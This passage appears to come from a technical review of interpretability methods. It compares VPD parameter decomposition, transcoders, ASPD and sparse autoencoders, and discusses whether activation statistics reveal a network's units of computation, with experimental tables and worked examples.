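A and B cancel, so we can remove both together but not either one alone. If we tested only joint removal, both would count as unimportant on this input, and the average number of important parts would be 0.11, barely more than the 0.10 for a single part that reads (1, −1). Under VPD's rule, both A and B are important on this input, and the average rises to 0.29. The rule therefore gives a much clearer reason to prefer the feature's true read direction.

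The same example shows why the choice of masks matters. If A and B both have importance 0, random masks give an average squared error of 0.33, while the worst masks give 2. VPD trains on both kinds. Its loss has five terms:

- **Stochastic loss.** This measures how far the output changes when r is random. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.
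- **Adversarial loss.** This is the same divergence, but gradient ascent adjusts r to make it as large as possible.
- **Minimality.** This penalises the sum of gᵖ over all parts. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the sum comes closer to a count of the important parts.
- **Frequency.** This penalises a part slightly more per use if it is important on many tokens.
- **Remainder.** This penalises the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. The masks can also remove this difference, because its importance is always 0.

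The frequency term discourages parts that combine unrelated computations. If one part is important on 1,000 tokens, the term is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or 9,967. Splitting it into two parts that are each important on 500 of those tokens lowers the total to 8,969, whereas minimality alone would give no reason to split it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, and say there may be better ones.

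### A 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and perceptron layers, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, into 38,912 parts. After training, 9,972 of these parts were in use, and processing a token required 205 of them on average.

The table shows the model's prediction loss with different masks. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

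| Parts kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts add up to almost exactly the original model, but keeping only the important ones loses much of what the model learned in training. Other methods have the same problem. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents left it at 10% by this measure, although the percentages are hard to compare between models.

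The decomposition also fails under a thorough adversarial search, which can make the predictions far worse than uniform guessing by removing only parts that VPD labels unimportant. With 20 steps of search for the worst masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 with 80 steps, 25.3 with 160 and 40.2 with 320. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would result in a divergence of at most 10.8.

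Complete robustness may be unrealistic for a network in superposition, because its inactive parts still add a little interference. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add 0.001 or −0.001 at random. Their total is typically about 0.1, but if a search removes all the negative ones, it rises to about 5. To limit this effect, Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use the same masks for a batch of 128 texts, so that it would find systematic faults instead of fitting the noise in one text. The decomposition still failed. They consider it less robust than they would like and do not know how much robustness is enough.

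Even an imperfect adversarial search can expose a misleading explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model predicts the closing bracket in "< u , v >". When they removed the parts that seemed unnecessary, the remaining 14 were enough to predict the bracket, but this set failed under adversarial masks. A larger set, found with adversarial search, better explained the role of the second attention layer. In the original model, removing that layer's output parts at "v" lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the larger set lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but left it near 1 when only the important parts were on. Without adversarial masks, a researcher would have concluded that those parts didn't matter.

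In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a part of the model that was important mainly on the first characters of emoticons such as ":)". They kept its read direction and pointed its write direction towards the token "o", so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a conventional small weight update trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They had also chosen a task for which the model had several specialised parts.

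A separate network computes the importances. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it describes. It also takes the whole text as input, including later tokens. Researchers can check its predictions by removing parts, but they cannot explain from the parts alone when each one matters.

### Comparison with transcoders

For a perceptron layer that turns x into y, a transcoder predicts y from x by calculating

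z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

where f leaves only a few entries of z active. Training minimises the squared difference between y and ŷ. Each latent has a read direction in the layer's input space and a write direction in its output space, much like a rank-one part. But a transcoder replaces the perceptron with a different, usually wider one, and its latents don't have to add up to the original weights. A cross-layer transcoder lets each latent write to several later layers as well.

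Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four perceptron layers of their model with each method's reconstruction. At the same sparsity, VPD raised the prediction loss less than either kind of transcoder. This held whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per perceptron or active parameters. However, the comparison favoured VPD because they had trained it to preserve the model's final output, while they had trained the transcoders only to reproduce each layer.

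The advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. This can be done by giving each transcoder either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in prediction loss for ordinary, per-layer transcoders.

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
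| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but failed badly under the others. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of reproducing what each layer does. VPD's stability is good evidence that it stays closer to the model's own computation, though it is also trained on a much wider range of masks.

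Bushnaq and colleagues compared interpretability using intruder detection, in which a language model sees several texts on which a part is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's parts scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the final output, but only after they ignored importances below 0.1. Ignoring these seems reasonable, since it raised the prediction loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

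### Parts in use as capacity grows

Larger transcoders tend to split features, as larger SAEs do. VPD's masks should prevent this. Suppose we add a third part to the next layer's weights that gives the correct output when both of the miniature layer's features are on, and call the two original parts unimportant on those inputs. The masks can then turn the original parts back on, which doubles the output. So adding a separate direction for "both at once", a shortcut that sparse coding rewards, doesn't work in VPD.

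Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of parts. Between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were in use at every size (counted with a different threshold from the one that gave 9,972), and sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is strong evidence that VPD doesn't keep producing narrower parts whenever it has room for them.

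In a second test, which made the dictionary eight times as large, 57% of the smaller transcoder's latents had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's parts. This result is harder to interpret than the first because the VPD runs generally had little similarity to each other, and a part with no match also counts as unsplit.

VPD's directions also vary between training runs. The table gives the average similarity between each direction in one run and its nearest counterpart in a run with a different random seed.

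| Directions | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, read | 0.52 |
| VPD, write | 0.48 |
| Transcoder trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoder trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| VPD before training | 0.13 |

Different runs can therefore produce the same number of parts without producing the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they consider repeatability less important than faithfulness. Even so, a researcher who wants to name the directions needs to know that another run may return different ones.

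### Larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) is the most direct challenge to VPD. It compares VPD with its own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), on one weight matrix in each of three models. The table gives intruder-detection scores, where 0.20 is chance.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
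| VPD with a local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

VPD was at or near chance on the two larger models, and ignoring low importances did not help. It was also poor at targeted edits. Cao and colleagues chose a latent from a separate SAE, removed the parts with the strongest effect on it, and compared the change in that latent with the changes in the others. On Qwen, these edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random parts when they were based on ASPD, and 0.9 times as well targeted when they were based on VPD.

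Cao and colleagues argue that VPD learns poorly in deep models because its training signal comes from the final output, many layers away from the matrix in question. The "local loss" in the table partly tests this explanation by also training the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output. It improved VPD's scores only slightly. Tuning may be another cause. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the minimality penalty and both learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model, while Cao and colleagues used the same penalty weight for all three models. They also trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion for the original VPD. Their results show that VPD does not transfer easily to larger models, but they don't rule out that it could work there.

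ASPD uses an SAE-like encoder to choose which parts of a weight matrix are active. Each latent in a sparse code for the residual stream switches on one part, and that part's own read direction then determines how much it writes. A transcoder for a single matrix is a special case in which the same read direction both switches the part on and determines how much it writes. ASPD therefore brings back the assumption that activations have a sparse code. It drops VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the weights and that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, which Cao and colleagues found had mixed or harmful effects on the scores. Without these requirements, however, ASPD loses VPD's main protection against splitting features, and Cao and colleagues did not test whether ASPD splits features into more parts as capacity grows.

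Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026), instead try to reduce the amount of computation needed. Their method finds only the parts that a model uses on chosen inputs and groups everything else into one large part. They used it to extract a submodel for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, from a four-layer transformer.

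Below the online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader objected that the approach relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens, while the most important computations, such as those behind sustained deception, might be active on many. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find such parts. In the second attention layer, for example, a query part that is important on 97% of tokens and a key part that is important on nearly 100% together direct attention to recent tokens. VPD would struggle to separate several computations in one layer that were all necessary on every token. Its loss also would not reward separating two computations that the model always uses together, just as ICA, NMF and sparse coding merge two features that are always on together.

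## Whether activation statistics reveal the units of computation

ICA, NMF and sparse coding return directions, but researchers usually hope that these directions are also the units in which the network computes. For methods that look only at activation statistics, this depends on four premises:

1. The network represents distinct features.
2. The features leave a statistical mark on the activation vectors, because they are independent and non-Gaussian, never negative, or rarely active.
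3. The best dictionary under the matching prior consists of these features, and not of structure that was already in the text.
4. The network computes with what it represents.

The uniqueness theorems take the first two premises for granted and prove part of the third. None of them covers the fourth.

### Distinct features

A network may have no fixed list of features. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, point out that if a small, finite set of features made up the activations, a sparse autoencoder would find it. In practice, larger dictionaries keep dividing features into narrower ones, and a large enough dictionary could give every input its own direction.

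The method causes part of this splitting, though. The miniature layer has exactly two features, but sparse coding adds a direction for "both at once". VPD's masks remove the advantage of adding such directions, and the number of parts in use then stayed almost constant as capacity grew. This is some evidence of a finite structure, although separate runs found different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues add that one must first accept that networks outside toy examples have true mechanisms. For many purposes, it is enough that networks have some distinct features, as the latents that recur in SAEs of many sizes suggest, even if no complete list exists.

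### A mark on the statistics

The modular-addition network whose algorithm Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail has features that violate all three priors. Its important quantities are the cosine and sine of w(a + b) at five frequencies w. They are almost never zero, and each is negative about half the time. They are also not independent. Because the modulus, 113, is prime, the cosine and sine at one frequency determine the sum modulo 113, which determines the other eight values.

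A method can find the right directions even when its prior is wrong. A projection that follows one frequency has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, while an equal mixture of two frequencies usually has about −0.75, so ICA might separate the frequencies. Language also gives more reason to expect sparse features than addition does, because any one text leaves out most topics and words.

There is direct evidence that language-model activations carry such a mark. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a model's ordinary activations and on its activations when it received Gaussian noise instead of words. The SAEs usually reconstructed the ordinary activations much better. But the same experiment showed that a network's activations can carry this mark even when the network has learned nothing.

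### Transformers with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by Gaussian random numbers, with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
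- the model as it was before training began
- a control, which kept the trained weights but received fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding

The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active per token, and were trained on 100 million tokens. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each of 100 random latents per SAE. It then read texts with some tokens highlighted and judged whether those tokens activated the latent.

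In Heap and colleagues' plots, the score curves for trained and random networks lie close together, far from the noise control. Variance explained and the similarity between original and reconstructed vectors also did not clearly separate trained from random networks. Another standard measure is how much of the model's predictive ability remains when the SAE's output replaces the model's activations. It is not useful for this comparison because a random network predicts badly with or without the SAE.

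Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is zero if a latent responds to only one token. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features, but stayed low in random networks. For example, one latent in a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Some latents in the trained networks responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, which hardly ever happened in the random ones.

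A short calculation shows why a random network can look so orderly. Suppose the miniature layer's activation vectors pass through a random invertible matrix W. Since

W(As) = (WA)s

the write directions change but the code does not. It is exactly as independent, non-negative and sparse as before, so no prior on the code can reveal whether the network learned these features or merely passed them on. Even random embeddings give each word its own direction, so the activations start out as a very sparse description of the text. A transformer also contains nonlinear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, a random two-layer perceptron seemed to make its inputs easier to describe sparsely.

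This result doesn't refute the third premise. The latent for "Stark" matches something in the text, and a later layer could use it. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are at fault, and that SAEs may still capture something extra in trained networks. Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison supports them, because SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 had few latents that reappeared across runs. But a high average explanation score is not evidence that a dictionary has found anything the network learned.

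### Dictionaries with random parts

Even if the right features exist, training may not find them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with an average of 20 active in each. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in its dictionary. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and three other types recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common features.

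This test is harsh because the compressed-sensing expression k log(m/k) is about 102, slightly more than the number of dimensions. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that the data did determine the directions in that case, so the other SAEs failed for a different reason.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some of the SAE weights frozen at random values. The table compares these with fully trained SAEs. The variance figures are for JumpReLU SAEs, and the editing scores are for BatchTopK SAEs on the test of changing one fact without changing others.

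| What stays random | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Write directions, within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Write directions, completely | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Read directions, completely | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The second row is less damaging than it looks, because a similarity of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by 37°. A write direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore end with a similarity of 0.6 to that feature. SAEs with completely random write directions did clearly worse on both measures.

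On sparse probing with a single latent, however, a BatchTopK SAE with random write directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Probing uses only the read directions, which were still trained in that SAE. More worryingly, an SAE with random read directions scored 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50. With over 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance.

Reconstruction is a poor guide for another reason. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, when computation is limited, reconstruction can look finished while the similarity between the write directions of separately trained SAEs is still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries.

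### Represented but not used

Barez and colleagues recall that between 2016 and 2019, researchers used linear probes to find many kinds of information in activations, but they caution against inferring too much from its presence. A later layer may not use that information, just as a layer that only adds the miniature layer's two features does not use the difference between them.

Braun and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small. Before layer 10, the leading PCA direction mostly distinguishes the first token of a text, where activations are exceptionally large, from the rest. When they replaced the component along this direction at all other positions with its value from another text, the model's predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the first 30 PCA directions. An ordinary SAE still reproduced this component accurately, and 593 of the SAE's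 latents formed a cluster pointing away from the direction.

One response is to keep the sparse code but change what the SAE has to preserve. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAE replaces the activation vector with its reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and minimises

KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ zᵢ

where y and ŷ are the model's predictions before and after the replacement, z is the code and φ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. The reconstruction may then differ from the original in any way that leaves the predictions alone. A second version also penalises errors in the activations of all later layers. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 that did about equally little damage to the model's predictions.

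| What the SAE has to preserve | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

About half of an ordinary SAE's active latents therefore represent detail that matters little for the output. Some of this detail comes from feature splitting. The ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "step-by-step", while the third SAE had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. The third SAE's latents were at least as easy to explain as the ordinary SAE's.

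The second SAE was trained only to match the network's predictions. Its reconstructions led to very different activations in later layers, and its directions changed with the random seed. The later layers apparently reached the same predictions through different computations. Training the SAE to match the later activations as well largely solved both problems. Both kinds of end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary one.

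### Sparse connections

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, add a different kind of downstream effect. They train one SAE on a perceptron's input x and another on its output y, and minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

where J_ij measures how much output latent i changes when input latent j changes slightly. The penalty favours pairs of dictionaries in which each input latent affects few output latents. Both SAEs keep only k latents active, so at most k² entries of J matter for any token. This reduces a calculation with about a trillion entries per batch to a manageable one, and training the pair takes about twice as long as training one SAE.

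Suppose again that the miniature layer's two features feed separate neurons in the next layer. The features' two write directions have two non-zero effects on these neurons, out of a possible four, while the current layer's neurons have three and the PCA axes have four. Choosing the directions with the sparsest connections therefore selects the features here, as long as we describe the output by its neurons.

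The preference disappears if the output dictionary can change too, because for any basis of a linear layer's input, we can choose output directions so that each input direction affects only one of them. If we did this starting from the two neurons, the connections would be perfectly sparse, but the code would have 0.29 active directions on average instead of 0.20. Much of the choice of basis therefore still depends on how sparse the code is.

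In Pythia-410M, with k = 32, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries in J. With λ around 0.5, the SAEs harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than ordinary SAEs did, and their explanation scores were similar. The entries of J describe only the effects of small changes, but the relations between latents were mostly linear. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input latent by 1, a large change given a median value of 2.5, J correctly predicted the effect for 97.7% of pairs.

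Farnik and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a transformer with random weights. With either kind of SAE, J was sparser in the trained network, and the penalty made much more difference there. Sparse connections therefore reflect something that the network has learned, unlike explanation scores. However, the method covers only one perceptron layer at a time, and they found it hard to interpret the most strongly connected pairs of latents properly.

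### What a proposed algorithm adds and risks

Mechanistic methods still rely on the four premises. The Local Interaction Basis averages over a sample of inputs, distributed alignment search compares runs on chosen inputs, and VPD trains on billions of tokens, so all three could miss anything those inputs don't reveal. They also need an assumption of simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts. VPD's minimality penalty is therefore also a sparsity prior, but it applies to the parts needed to process an input rather than to the active directions.

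A proposed algorithm adds predictions about interventions, which can distinguish between dictionaries that fit the activations equally well. For example, the directions "dog" and "labrador" fit the same data as the merged pair. But if one neuron in the next layer responds to "dog" alone and another to "labrador" alone, the weights are evidence for the unmerged description. In the modular-addition network, the algorithm identified ten directions whose removal made the network's predictions worse than guessing, although the statistics of those directions match none of the usual priors.

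A proposed algorithm can pass its own test and still be wrong. Suppose that neurons after the miniature layer read its two features separately, each with a ReLU, and that the network outputs "yes" if their total exceeds 0.75. A researcher proposes that the layer stores one variable, the number of active features, and tests this by swapping the component along the 22.5° axis between inputs. All 16 combinations of source and target give the predicted answer. But copying from an input with only the first feature into an empty one turns on both features at half strength, a combination that never occurs in the layer's real activations, so the swap produces the predicted answer in a way the network doesn't.

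Starting from a proposed algorithm also limits what researchers can find. Those who looked for black and white pieces in the Othello network would have missed that it represents pieces as "mine" and "yours". A statistical method can return a direction that nobody thought to look for, so it is most useful to combine the two approaches, using statistics to suggest candidates and interventions to test them.

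### How reliable the benchmarks are

Benchmarks might settle which directions are better if they measured the right thing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench* because most earlier work relied on indirect measures of unclear practical relevance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated its tests by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds, following scores during training, and comparing scores with true quality on artificial data with 16,384 known features.

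The table gives some of the results. The second column is the smallest difference between two single scores that is unlikely to be noise. The third is the rank correlation between the score and how closely the SAE's directions match the true ones.

| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.039 | 0.60 |
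| Correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Explanation score | 0.016 | not tested |

The 0.60 correlation for targeted perturbation is misleading, because the score correlated even more strongly with quality (0.71) on features too rare for the SAE to have learned. With 10 latents, the correlation was −0.03. With 500 latents, scores on both perturbation and correlation removal fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. On correlation removal with 10 latents, an artificial SAE with the exact true directions and code scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

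This weakens two earlier results. Liu and Han found that ICA scored higher than public SAEs on targeted perturbation when they removed few coefficients, but that is now weak evidence for ICA. Ye and colleagues found that SAEs scored 0.129 higher than neurons on correlation removal. That gap is too large to be seed noise, but it isn't clear that a higher score means a better dictionary.

Sparse probing did better, especially in a version with 113 datasets instead of 5, but it still saturates early. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished four SAEs that differed in one setting, and four of those 7 measure only reconstruction.

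Chanin's artificial data are sparse combinations of fixed directions, so they satisfy the first two premises by construction. A test that passes his audit can measure how well an SAE finds such directions where they exist, but not whether a language model has them or computes with them.

### Comparisons with supervised directions

Two studies from 2025 found that SAE latents did not do well against directions that researchers fit to labelled examples, although one might expect them to if they were the network's own features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared classifiers that use a few SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE classifiers did worse when data was scarce or mislabelled, and when the test data differed from the training data.

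The other study, *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), introduced a benchmark for steering. It rates texts much as Shafran and colleagues did, but also for how well they follow an instruction. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means directions, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than either.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute much of the SAEs' poor performance to their labels. They relabelled latents by matching each one's activity to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the latents that also affected the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each. With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights, but still fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because the model was trained to follow instructions.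 Their result suggests that the dictionaries already contained useful directions that were poorly labelled. But choosing latents with labelled data loses part of the appeal of an unsupervised method.

If a dictionary detects a concept less accurately than a supervised direction does, that is a practical failure, but it is weaker evidence about the units of computation. Suppose the concept in the miniature layer is "at least one feature is on". The better of the two true features misses 9% of inputs, while a supervised probe or the leading PCA coefficient makes no mistakes. The true dictionary does worse because the concept is a combination of features. A supervised direction can therefore be the best one for detecting a person's concept without being a unit the network uses.

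### Comparisons nobody has run

The studies discussed so far rarely compare statistical and mechanistic bases directly. Bushnaq et al. compared the Local Interaction Basis with PCA but not with ICA, its closest statistical counterpart. The comparisons for VPD used transcoders, whose prior is also sparsity, but not ICA or semi-NMF. Braun et al. and Farnik et al. added downstream effects to SAEs, but no study here adds them to ICA or semi-NMF.

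The modular-addition network would be a good first test because its important directions are known. One could fit ICA, semi-NMF, an SAE, the Local Interaction Basis and VPD to it and measure how well each recovers the five planes, one for each frequency.

A second useful experiment would repeat Heap and colleagues' control with ICA and semi-NMF. A random invertible matrix leaves the code unchanged, so both methods should also find nameable directions in a random transformer. If annotators labelled nearly as many ICA components there as Liu and Han's annotators did in trained models, those labels would mostly describe the text.
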